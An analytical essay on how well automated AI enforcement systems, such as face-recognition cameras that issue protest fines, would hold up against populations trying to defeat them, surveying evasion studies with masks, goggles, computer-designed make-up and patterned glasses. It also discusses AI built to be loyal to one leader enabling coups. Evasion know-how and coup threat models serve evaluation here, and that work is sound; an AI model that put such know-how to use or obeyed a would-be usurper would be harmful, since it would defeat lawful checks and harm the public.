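# How robust AI enforcers must be against populations that resist them

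## What AI enforcers are and why resistance matters to them

An AI enforcer is an automated system that detects, identifies, penalises or physically stops people on behalf of an authority, with little or no human help. Examples would include a network of street cameras that recognises a demonstrator's face and sends her a fine, or an armed drone that breaks up a crowd without a human pilot. Governments have so far relied on soldiers, police officers, informers and clerks to do this work, and these people sometimes refuse orders. Several writers worry that machines would not refuse, and that a ruler with enough of them could govern against the will of nearly everyone.

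The worry assumes that the machines would keep working after the people in the street set out to defeat them. A resisting population consists of many people who try to defeat enforcement, share what works and change methods when one fails. Such a population tests that assumption much more severely than an ordinary accuracy trial does.

### Why rulers have needed people

In *Reflections on Violence*, Hannah Arendt (1969) wrote that "no government exclusively based upon the means of violence has ever existed." She argued that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers, and that slave masters, whose slaves always outnumbered them, ruled more through solidarity with one another than through better weapons. Her most recent example was France in 1968, when a student revolt shook the state and President de Gaulle travelled to see his generals and won their support with concessions.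 Arendt remarked that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two ways this dependence limits a government. A government cannot badly mistreat its own forces, or the part of the population from which it recruits them, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse an order, either as whole organisations or one officer at a time. Serbian police did this during the struggle to oust Slobodan Milošević, when they heard orders over the radio to shoot at protesters marching on Belgrade and did nothing. According to *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), one of them found the choice easy because he knew his children were in the crowd. Nennstiel (2025) calls such refusal "security force disobedience",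 notes that it ranges from covert to open, and treats it as something resistance movements work to bring about.

This check is probably less dependable than the stories suggest. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) describe the evidence that nonviolent campaigns win over security forces as limited and mixed, partly because existing measures lump different kinds of disloyalty together. After separating the kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to set off large-scale shifts of loyalty. AI enforcers would therefore remove a real but uneven protection.

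### The argument that AI removes the need

Arendt wrote that robot soldiers would be the one exception to her rule, because they would eliminate the human factor and might let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) develops this idea in detail. It argues that power is spread through society because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of these jobs, and its builders could make it loyal to a single person. Military competition would push governments to adopt it, and a crisis would cut short the scrutiny. People's reluctance to carry out unlawful orders, which the paper regards as a crucial check on power throughout history, would then no longer constrain the person in charge.

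They expect real pressure to build AI systems that follow the law, and do not think AI would serve leaders slavishly by default. But they worry that leaders will push the other way, and that nobody has specified well what a machine should do when a commander's orders conflict with the law. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so they would give little help to a president who attempted a coup, whereas current law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions. The same reasoning applies to clerks. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them in full, selectively if desired.

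AI companies have taken up the argument too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, describes the need for cooperation as a "natural check" on illegitimate power grabs. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have required, and to refuse as a soldier might. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said his main concern about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", The Decoder reported. Training AI models to refuse is a partial answer at best, because a government that builds its own enforcer can leave out that training.

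*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disagrees, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. On its account, such states control their servants through threats, which don't work on software that lacks experience and emotion, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty. This argument has some force against handing a state over to general-purpose AI agents, but much less against using a camera and a billing system, which don't need to be loyal to work.

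The April 2025 argument assumes more capable AI than some enforcement needs, but it underestimates what controlling a hostile population requires. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, far beyond the systems of its day, and fining people from camera footage takes nothing of the kind. But the argument is about seizing power, for which a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out, whereas an enforcer must make a hostile city obey day after day. Davidson himself cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society would not cooperate, and he adds that powerful AI might replace the uncooperative. Replacing striking workers does not stop a hostile crowd, though. The equipment would also have to work on people who want it to fail. Arendt's essay gives reasons both to expect that it would and to doubt it. She thought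 violence would win a head-on clash with popular power, calling the outcome "hardly in doubt", yet she had seen an enormous superiority in weapons become helpless in Vietnam against a badly equipped but well organised opponent.

### From the camera to the fine

If a city has banned gatherings in its main square and a woman walks past a street camera on her way to one, an AI enforcer has to complete five stages before she owes any money.

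- Sensing: the camera records her, as a run of video frames.
- Detecting: software finds a person in those frames and marks where her face is.
- Identifying: software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares it with the numbers for faces already on file. If one is similar enough, she has a name.
- Deciding: the system checks whether this named person broke a rule. She may live on the square, or have a press card.
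- Acting: the system issues the fine and collects it. In other designs this stage is a locked gate, or a robot that blocks her way.

Every stage must succeed, so small weaknesses compound. If each of the five stages worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 77% of the time.

British police already automate the first three with live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of people wanted by the police or courts. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* explains that the software measures features such as the distance between the eyes and produces an alert when a face is similar enough to one on the watchlist. People take over after the alert. An officer at the scene decides whether to speak to the person, according to a Metropolitan Police leaflet. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use*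 (2026) reports that in a six-month pilot with cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests. London's police attribute about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024 to the technology, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

Because officers make every stop, this falls short of an AI enforcer as defined here, but it shows that surveillance is the first part of enforcement to need less labour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of keeping up surveillance at scale. The cameras are also spreading beyond the police. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that two English councils, North Tyneside and Preston, each run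 more than 100 cameras with built-in face recognition. Georgia's system of fines for protesters, which a later section examines, goes further towards automating the penalty.

The authority could also fine the woman without recognising her as she walks past. Later identification means naming people from stored footage or records days or months after an event, which gives the authority a second try with better software and more photographs. British policy limits this, since the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* promises immediate deletion of the biometric data of anyone not on the watchlist, but an authority that wanted to punish a whole crowd would keep everything.

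### Four kinds of resistance

Resisters can attack the chain in different places, and the place determines what goes wrong.

| Kind | What resisters do | Stage under attack | What becomes of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Change what the system senses, for instance by covering a face | Detecting, identifying | The software finds no face, or attaches no name or the wrong one |
| Denial | Blind, jam or destroy equipment | Sensing, and the links between stages; also acting, where a machine does it | No usable image arrives, or no order gets out |
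| Decoy | Present an object, person or signal that resembles a target | Deciding, acting | The system spends its effort on nothing, or penalises a bystander |
| Data poisoning | Alter the data that the system learns from or searches | Detecting, identifying, before anyone walks past | A clear picture of her face leads to the wrong record |

Evasion and decoys both change what the camera captures, and a mask of another person's face can do the work of both by hiding the wearer and incriminating someone else. Denial is easier for the operator to notice than evasion. A disabled camera shows up on a status screen within minutes, while a person the software never detected leaves no log entry, so the operator may believe the system works well even when people routinely evade it. Denial still has an advantage for resisters, because footage that was never recorded cannot be used to identify them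 later.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

An enforcer can miss a real target, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a person or object that is not a target. In face recognition, the basic measure of misses is the false non-match rate, which is how often a system fails to match two images of the same person. Its counterpart, the false match rate, is how often the system matches images of two different people.

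Both rates hang on a single setting. The software gives each pair of images a similarity score $s$, and the operator chooses a threshold $t$ at or above which the pair counts as a match:

$$\text{false non-match rate} = P(s < t \mid \text{same person})$$

$$\text{false match rate} = P(s \geq t \mid \text{different people})$$

Raising $t$ makes the system miss more real targets but mistakenly flag fewer strangers. Only better software or better images can reduce both errors.

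Even a very low false match rate can produce many false alarms at scale. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so with $N$ people on the list, the chance of a false alarm per passer-by is roughly $N$ times the false match rate (while the product is small). Suppose the list holds 10,000 people and the false match rate is one in ten million. Then one innocent passer-by in a thousand would trigger an alert, and a crowd the size of Croydon's 470,000 would produce 470 false alarms, more than the 173 arrests in the real pilot. The list size and false match rate in this example are invented. In London an officer can catch such errors, though not always, and campaigners cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match. A fully automatic system would send the fine without an officer checking the match.

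People who resist the system can use this trade-off to cause more false alerts, even when they fail to hide from it. Suppose the woman's face normally scores 0.80 against her file photograph, the threshold is 0.60, and a scarf lowers her score to 0.50. The operator can still catch her by lowering the threshold to 0.45, but then every stranger who scores between 0.45 and 0.60 against somebody on the list also sets off an alert.

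Researchers who test ways to evade a system usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either trials or video frames in which the system fails. These two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a method works in 90% of frames, a person is in view for 50 frames, and the system can identify them from any one frame in which the method fails. If the frames were independent, the person would escape in only about 0.5% of walks past the camera ($0.9^{50}$). The true figure would be higher, perhaps far higher, because neighbouring frames look much alike, but a 90% rate per frame does not mean that nine people in ten get past.

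### Why ordinary accuracy does not carry over

Most accuracy figures come from benign tests, in which nobody is trying to make the system fail. These tests measure average error over the people and conditions that happen to turn up. An opponent tries to choose conditions that make the system fail.

Two systems can each miss 1% of targets when nobody is trying to evade them, yet perform very differently once people resist. Suppose one misses targets at random, because of passing blur for example, while the other misses everyone who wears a certain kind of hat, which 1% of people do. Once a crowd learns about the hat, the first system still misses 1%, but the second misses everyone who can get one. The original test could neither predict these results nor show which system would do better. Shared software makes this worse, because a trick that fools one camera will tend to fool every camera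 running the same program, whereas two police officers seldom have exactly the same blind spot.

In symbols, write $e(x)$ for the system's error on a case $x$, and $A$ for the set of changes that the opponent is able to make. A benign test estimates the average of $e(x)$. Against an opponent who always finds the best change, the figure that counts is the average of

$$\max_{a \in A} e(a(x))$$

The opponent can always do nothing, so this second average can never be lower than the first. Failing a benign test, in which nobody resists, is therefore enough to rule a system out, but passing one doesn't show that the system is robust enough.

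The gap between the two averages depends on $A$, and real opponents are limited in what they can do. They have to find the weakness, afford the materials and accept the risk of arrest, and some methods work only under awkward conditions. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) reports that researchers recently fooled the American company Flock's licence-plate readers by wrapping a car in specially designed patterns, but in that test the trick worked only with the car's windows covered. An error rate under resistance therefore means little unless we know who was resisting and with what means. The error rate alone also doesn't settle whether a machine could replace a police officer, because people fool police officers too.

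## Fixing the task, the opponent and what counts as defeat

Evaluators should write down what would count as failure before they test whether an AI enforcer could replace police officers. Otherwise the vendor can pick whichever figure came out well. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends the same order for testing safeguards against misuse of AI models. It says developers should first state what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the threat actors and assumptions, and then gather evidence. The specification should include a threat model, which describes the opponent's goals, knowledge, resources and tolerance for risk. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, attack success rates from different threat models can't be compared.

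The specification also has to cover every step from the camera to the fine. The US Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems (2024) requires testers to evaluate a model together with the equipment and people around it. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not reflect its performance in use. For example, a detector may find 99% of faces while the fines office posts half its letters to old addresses.

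### Three tasks

The same cameras can serve three different tasks, and a trick that ruins one may leave the others intact.

An authority that relies on later penalties, such as fines sent weeks after a protest, wants most people to conclude that going isn't worth it. It can succeed even if it misses many protesters each time. If it identifies a regular protester at 10% of gatherings, independently each time, it has a 65% chance of catching her at least once in ten ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). The authority is therefore defeated if the share of participants it penalizes stays below the level that deters them, measured over a whole campaign and after it has finished searching its stored footage. Wrong penalties also matter, because if the system fines people who stayed at home about as often as people who went, the fines give nobody a reason to stay at home.

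Finding particular organisers leaves much less room for misses. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a group of banned people, all with their faces in a database, who want to get at least one member into a restricted area. Suppose twenty of them try and the system catches each with 95% probability. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Whether this counts as defeat depends on what the authority wanted. The system has probably failed if a single organiser can run the protest, but catching nineteen of the twenty is a clear success if the aim was to arrest most of the leadership. The period could be an evening for a guarded building or several weeks for a manhunt.

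Stopping a crowd on the spot takes minutes or hours. The machines only have to notice people and block them, so identifying them hardly matters. Defeat might mean that 500 people hold a square for an hour. Fining all 500 the following month would not undo that defeat, though it might well count as success for an authority that relies on later penalties.

### Describing the opponent

The threat model starts with the opponent's goal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI systems into those that make the system unavailable, those that make it produce wrong results, and those that extract private information from it. Resisters have broader goals, such as holding a square or keeping their jobs, and they may achieve either without causing an error in any software. Gilmer and colleagues treat such an easier route as a sign that a study of errors alone has missed something important.

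An opponent may know nothing about the system, know part of it, or have a complete copy. Researchers call the extremes "black-box" and "white-box", but *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers use these terms inconsistently. One study's black-box attacker had no access even to substitute data, while another's had ready-made models for the same task. It is safer to list what resisters have, such as the vendor's name, a copy of the software, or some way to learn whether a trick worked. Fines provide such a way, because a protester who never receives one has some evidence that the trick worked. Delaying fines by several months would slow this learning, but would presumably weaken deterrence too.

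To set the budget, evaluators can borrow from biometric testing, where laboratories try to fool face or fingerprint readers. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), an industry standard, sorts attacks by "attack potential", roughly the effort and expertise they need. In the scheme that the biometrics researcher Schuckers (2026) presents, attacks at the top level require more than seven days, experts and specialised or custom-made equipment. This scale needs adjusting before it fits a protest, because many top-level attacks imitate a particular person and require detailed data about that person's face. Someone who only wants to avoid recognition doesn't need data about anyone else's face.

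How conspicuous a disguise can be depends on who is watching. A bizarre mask is a poor choice at a guarded checkpoint but a good one in front of an unattended camera. An authority can ban masks, but if it uses cameras to issue the fines, it still has to identify the wearers.

Finally, some people accept punishment. A protester who is willing to pay a fine or go to prison defeats enforcement that relies on later penalties, even if she doesn't hide her identity. Her willingness to be punished doesn't help her against machines that physically block the street.

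### What a population adds

Testing one evader at a time misses much of this opponent's strength. Cost is the simplest example. If a method costs $D$ to design and $c$ to copy, then $n$ people pay

$$\frac{D}{n} + c$$

each. With an invented design cost of €50,000 and copies at €20, a lone evader pays €50,020 and each of 10,000 protesters pays €25. Schuckers told Biometric Update, in *Biometric PAD standards in competition against spoof attacks, not each other*, that testers might skip the highest level of attack because testing it is expensive and perhaps only a nation-state would mount it. That is reasonable for a phone lock. It is much less reasonable when a few experts can publish a design for everyone else to copy.

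Large groups can also find weaknesses more easily. Gilmer and colleagues tested a highly regarded defence for software that reads handwritten digits by drawing a line across each image at a random angle. Without any knowledge of the model, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Thousands of protesters who each try something different are searching in a similar way, but they also need to find out which attempts worked.

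Sharing instructions for a trick is useful only if the trick works again for the next person. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues, who thought that a system that errs on a larger share of possible inputs should generally be easier to attack. He replied that the size of that share mostly doesn't matter for security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between different models. His criteria seem clearly better against a population, because the hat in the earlier example caused only a rare error but anyone could copy it. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports a case that fits his criteria, in which one outfit beat several separately proposed defences.

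Many people trying to get past a system at once can overwhelm it even if it makes no errors. If machines at the entrances to a square can stop 30 people a minute and 600 arrive within five minutes, 450 get through. An evaluator who sends volunteers past one by one would not see this.

### Crude methods and subtle ones

The evaluator has to decide which methods to try first. Gilmer and colleagues argue that real opponents use the simplest method that works. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defending AI systems against manipulated inputs, and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make their changes invisible, but found no compelling example. A popular example in this literature is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, but knocking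 the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

Evidence from industry mostly supports them. Apruzzese and colleagues examined fraudulent web pages that a commercial AI detector handled badly, and found simple tactics that were decades old. They found no evidence that attackers had computed gradients, which show which small changes to an input would mislead a model most, though they acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. But gradient-based attacks do work at least sometimes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to find small changes that defeated a detector in everyday use, and suggests that an attacker without gradients could make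 random changes and keep the best. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that attackers don't use gradients, since successful evasion leaves no log entry.

Another of their examples doesn't apply well to AI enforcers. They doubt that a driver would bother with a licence plate that makes a traffic camera misread it, because a person can review the photograph and anyone wrongly fined can go to court. They expect the driver to obscure the plate with something that looks like mud instead, which defeats the human reviewer as well. If nobody checks the photographs, a misreading stands unless somebody appeals. Taking people out of the system therefore makes subtle tricks more useful to resisters, and also lets them use blatant tricks that a person would spot.

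Subtlety matters most where an authority bans crude methods or has people around to notice them. The guards in the banned-faces example require visible faces, so a disguise has to pass for a real person's mostly uncovered face. Gilmer and colleagues also grant that a less noticeable method gives its user deniability and may go undetected for longer. Some clothing that hides its wearer from detection software is also designed to avoid people's notice. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that odd patterns on a T-shirt draw comments from people nearby, so it builds its patterns out of logos and cartoon characters. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes a garment whose pattern stays invisible until the wearer activates it. However, *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining a natural look with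 a strong effect remains difficult.

The evaluator should start with hats, scarves and umbrellas, and move on to computed patterns only if the system still works against those. The evaluator should spend more of the testing time on subtle methods when the task is to find organisers, who may have to walk past guards, than when it is to stop a crowd that isn't trying to hide.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

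*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, describes a famous case of crude evasion. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

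The retellings agree on most of this. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards, about 25 metres shorter. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) says the Marines invented the game, but the quotations in Task & Purpose suggest it was the idea of Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story. The three methods account for only five of the eight Marines. DARPA did not dispute the account when Business Insider asked. A spokesperson said it appeared to refer to an early prototype test, and that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a much harder setting. None of these accounts dates the exercise. DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015) announced the choice of developers that December, and DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination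 for Dismounted Units* (2018) reported a successful first test of what seems to be the follow-on programme. The exercise probably took place between the two.

One exercise can prove that a failure is possible, and this one also suggests why it happened. The system was trained on people walking, and nobody who beat it looked like a person walking. But we can't estimate a failure rate for AI enforcers from it. If the eight attempts were independent, eight successes would put the Marines' true success rate above 69% with 95% confidence, but they weren't independent, because the Marines in each pair used the same method. Counting the three known methods instead of the eight Marines lowers that bound to 37%, and either figure would apply only to that prototype in that place. The retellings also don't report how often the system detected Marines who simply walked up on the seventh day, so it may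 have been bad at detecting even people who weren't hiding. A proper trial would include some people who make no attempt to hide.

The Marines faced easy conditions, too. They knew the system's training data because they had supplied it, and they did not risk arrest or injury. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026.

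### One specification, worked through

The example is again the city that fines people for gathering in its main square. All the figures below are invented, and the 30% is a placeholder until the evaluator knows what level of risk deters people.

| Entry | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Task | Later penalties for people at banned gatherings of about 5,000 |
| Requirement | Fine at least 30% of those present within 60 days; send at most 1% of fines to the wrong person |
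| Period | Six gatherings over three months |
| Opponent's goal | Attend without receiving a fine |
| Knowledge | Partial: resisters know the vendor and see who gets fined, but have no copy of the software |
| Budget | €20 per person, plus €50,000 for shared designs |
| Conspicuousness | Any clothing, because no officers are present |
| Punishment | Most accept the risk of a fine; few would accept prison |
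| Population | Resisters share instructions after each gathering, and all may use one method on the same day |
| Defeat | The system misses either requirement, averaged over the last three gatherings |

Only the last three gatherings count, because the crowd needs the first three to learn. The trial must be large enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of fines are wrong, which takes about 300 fines with no errors. If the system fines 30% of participants, that means about 1,000 attendances, or roughly 330 volunteers at each of the three gatherings. Bystanders must also take part, because the system might wrongly fine them.

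The evaluator should also keep some methods of evasion secret from the vendor. A vendor who knew which hats the volunteers would wear could train the system on those hats. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, and Gilmer and colleagues propose leaving whole families of alterations out of training.

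## Testing identification when faces are masked, painted or disguised

The city in the worked example uses face recognition to fine people, so the obvious defence is to cover one's face. How well this works depends mostly on which part people cover. A surgical mask now barely hinders the best software when the wearer looks straight at the camera. Covering the eyes hinders recognition much more, at least with open-source software, and computer-designed make-up worked in one small experiment.

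### How software compares two faces

After detecting a face, the software finds landmarks such as the eyes and nose and uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard position. A neural network then converts the aligned image into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them.

No engineer decides what each number means. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, describe a common training method, which uses three photographs at a time: one of some person ($a$), another of the same person ($p$) and one of somebody else ($n$). Training adjusts the network $f$ until, as often as possible,

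$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + \alpha \le \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

In words, two lists from the same person should be closer together than lists from two different people, by at least a margin $\alpha$. The similarity score between a passer-by $x$ and a stored photograph $y$ is often the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(y)\|}$$

A score near 1 means that the lists point in almost the same direction.

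If a covering hides enough of the face, the detector may not find a face to compare. If it does find one, a mask still hides the mouth and chin from the network, and the fabric adds misleading information, so the match score against the wearer's file photograph falls. Make-up and patterned glasses hide very little, but they can alter the parts of the picture that most affect the list of numbers the network computes from the face. Anyone with a copy of a network can calculate which parts those are. The wearer usually wants only a low score, but if her altered list is close to a stranger's, the system fines the stranger instead.

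### Surgical masks and cooperative travellers

The biggest tests of masks date from the pandemic. In a study for NIST, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) used software to draw plain masks onto photographs of travellers entering the United States. They compared these with unmasked photographs from immigration applications, using 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The two sets held 6.2 million images of a million people.

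The testers set each algorithm's threshold so that it would accept no more than one stranger in 100,000. Without masks, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of travellers. With the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face, the best failed on about 5%. Other algorithms that did well on bare faces failed on 20% to 50%. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a set of slides from October 2020, compared two algorithms that failed on 0.4% and 1% of bare faces. With masks, they failed on 2.4% and 43%. A buyer who saw only the bare-face results would have found little difference between the two.

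For the median algorithm, failures rose about tenfold when a mask left the nose bare, 25-fold when it covered the nose in the usual way and 36-fold when it reached nearly to the eyes. Wide masks caused about twice as many failures as round ones. Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, and the team did not know why.

Developers quickly adapted their algorithms to masks. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. The median failure rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than before, and a few developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of ten. The best algorithms failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, though many still failed on 10% to 40%.

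Recognition of masked faces has continued to improve since 2020. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's continuing test as of December 2023, gives the best failure rate as 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without. The threshold it lists is ten times stricter than the one from 2020, so the improvement may be larger than the drop in failure rates, although the mix of masks may also differ. These results are probably out of date. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, reports that its latest entry in NIST's identification test made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry, though that test uses unmasked faces.

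Masks mostly cause algorithms to miss a match rather than name the wrong person. When only the new photograph showed a mask, false match rates usually fell slightly. When both photographs showed masks, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches. An authority would face this problem if it couldn't name a masked protester and instead tried to link photographs of her from several gatherings.

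These figures are hard to apply to a protest, mainly because the travellers were cooperating. Most of them looked at the camera, one at a time, because they wanted the match to succeed. The masks were added digitally, in plain colours, and left the eyes uncovered. The software also compared pairs of photographs instead of searching a list, so it could use a far looser threshold than a street system can. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 police test on London streets that identified 89% of a group of recruited subjects on a sunny day and wrongly flagged an estimated 0.017% of passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000. That works out at fewer than two false matches per 100 million comparisons, a standard nearly 600 times stricter than the one in NIST's 2020 studies. At such a threshold, masks would cause more misses than NIST measured,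 but we can't tell from its published rates how many more.

More video might not fix this. Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may also fail if the algorithm has a systematic problem with the mask, so a protester whose mask prevents identification in one frame has a good chance of going unidentified in the next.

### Covering the eyes

NIST's mask studies did not cover goggles or glasses, but Petrelli and colleagues did, though eyewear was not their focus. They asked six product designers to imagine ways of avoiding recognition, without discussing what the software could do. The designers came up with 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 on themselves, and 19 worked. By their account, the successful ones hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while masks that left both visible failed, as did most make-up.

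The team turned the best ideas into seven disguises, which 39 people wore while walking towards a camera positioned as it would be at an entry gate. Three were snoods, tubes of thin patterned fabric pulled up over the face. Another was a pair of safety goggles, which the team added after a researcher found that a phone wouldn't unlock for someone wearing a dusty pair.

The researchers ran every video through 54 combinations of open-source detectors, networks and distance measures, and reported the most accurate combination for each disguise. Accuracy was 88% to 100% for bare faces, depending on the ethnic group, and 18% to 56% for faces with snoods or goggles. These figures overstate how well the software would work in practice, for two reasons. An operator would have to pick one combination in advance, and quite a few scored zero against the snoods. The percentages are also shares of the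 names the software proposed, not of the people who walked past. For one snood, the best combination found only six faces in all the footage of the 22 white participants, so its 33% accuracy means it correctly named at most two people.

The test also put the software at a disadvantage, because the team used only open-source programs and accepts that commercial ones perform better. It chose them to keep control of the images of participants' faces. The samples were also small, with only eight or nine people in two of the three ethnic groups. In a pilot with 14 people, the snood that best prevented identification at the gate in the larger study worked poorly in a corridor, where one network still scored above 70% against it. Both networks identified every undisguised person at the gate in the pilot, but one scored no better than 70% on undisguised people in the corridor and in a hall with the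 camera high in a corner.

Wrong names may be a bigger problem for the city than misses. Its specification allows at most 1% of fines to go to the wrong person, but at 33% accuracy, two names in three are wrong. Raising the threshold would remove many of the wrong names, but also some of the right ones. The errors also fall unevenly across people. The software wrongly named one bearded man 55 times when white participants walked past with bare faces, and about 950 times when they wore disguises. There were ten times as many disguised videos, so the rate per video less than doubled, but the city would still fine him for many protests he didn't attend.

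### Make-up that a computer designs

Guetta and colleagues wanted a disguise that a guard wouldn't notice. They started with a photograph of the wearer and a copy of FaceNet, an older recognition network. The network's gradients showed which areas of the face mattered most for the match. They kept adding ordinary make-up to those areas on screen until FaceNet no longer recognised the person. A make-up artist then copied the design onto the real face.

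The target was ArcFace, a network that was not used in the design process. Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked down a corridor past two cameras three times. The table shows how often the system recognised them, as a share of the frames in which it found a face.

| Condition | Frames with a correct identification |
|---|---|
| No make-up | 47.57% |
| Random make-up of similar or greater intensity | 33.73% |
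| Designed make-up | 1.22% |

The comparison with random make-up makes this experiment better than most, because it shows that the effect comes from the design and not from make-up as such. But the system failed to recognise bare faces in more than half of the frames, so its recognition rate had little room to fall. Each person also walked only once per condition, so some of the gap between no make-up and random make-up could be chance.

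The per-frame recognition rate also exaggerates how many people would escape. The system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames, and under that rule it caught all 20 people without make-up and nobody with the designed make-up. But the software still recognised eight of the 20 in at least one frame when they wore the designed make-up. One man's percentages are consistent with six recognised frames out of 115, one short of an alert. A city searching stored footage could require only one recognised frame, which would catch eight of the 20 but produce more false matches.

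Testing against only ArcFace, which dates from 2019, is another limitation. We can't tell from success against it how the same faces would fare against a commercial product of 2026. A design made on FaceNet did carry over to ArcFace, which is some evidence that it would carry over to another system. Petrelli and colleagues, whose designers worked by intuition, found that most make-up failed, and they suspect that computing the design matters more than the make-up itself.

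The main drawback for a crowd is cost. The earlier formula divided the price of a design among everyone who copied it, but each of these designs fits only one face, so 5,000 protesters would need 5,000 designs, each applied by somebody skilled. The method makes more sense for an organiser who has to walk past guards.

### Glasses and dazzle

Patterned glasses are the best-known example of adversarial fashion. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed computed patterns on spectacle frames. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, report that the glasses succeeded up to 97% of the time at avoiding recognition and 75% at passing for somebody else. In Claudel and colleagues' comparison of impersonation methods, the glasses succeeded only 9.1% of the time. The two tests used different set-ups, so the lower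 figure doesn't show that the glasses have become less effective.

The researchers' own method, part of a project supported by Bedfordshire Police, generates a patch for any face without fresh training. Its patches achieved impersonation in about 27% of attempts against FaceNet, and reduced correct recognition from 98% to 76%. The researchers pasted the patches into images rather than having people wear them. They also tried to make patches look natural, using pictures of whole pedestrians. When they had access to the model, a natural-looking patch cut a standard score for finding the right person from 90% to 5%. Against an unfamiliar model, the natural-looking patch cut the score only from 72% to 43%, while a garish one cut it to 0.4%. A resister who doesn't know the software may therefore need a conspicuous patch.

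CV Dazzle, an art project from about 2010, used bold asymmetric make-up and hair to stop software from finding a face at all. It targeted a 2001 detection method that looked for a fixed arrangement of light and dark areas, such as dark eyes on either side of a bright nose. According to CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Makeup* (2026), modern detectors were trained on huge numbers of varied faces and can mostly cope with such make-up. CaraComp sells face recognition, and it explains this claim without giving test results. In the closest thing to a test, Petrelli and colleagues tried geometric make-up on themselves in 2021. It was the only make-up that beat their software, which ran two older networks. CV Dazzle probably doesn't work against a good current system, but the evidence for that is weaker than its reputation for being obsolete suggests.

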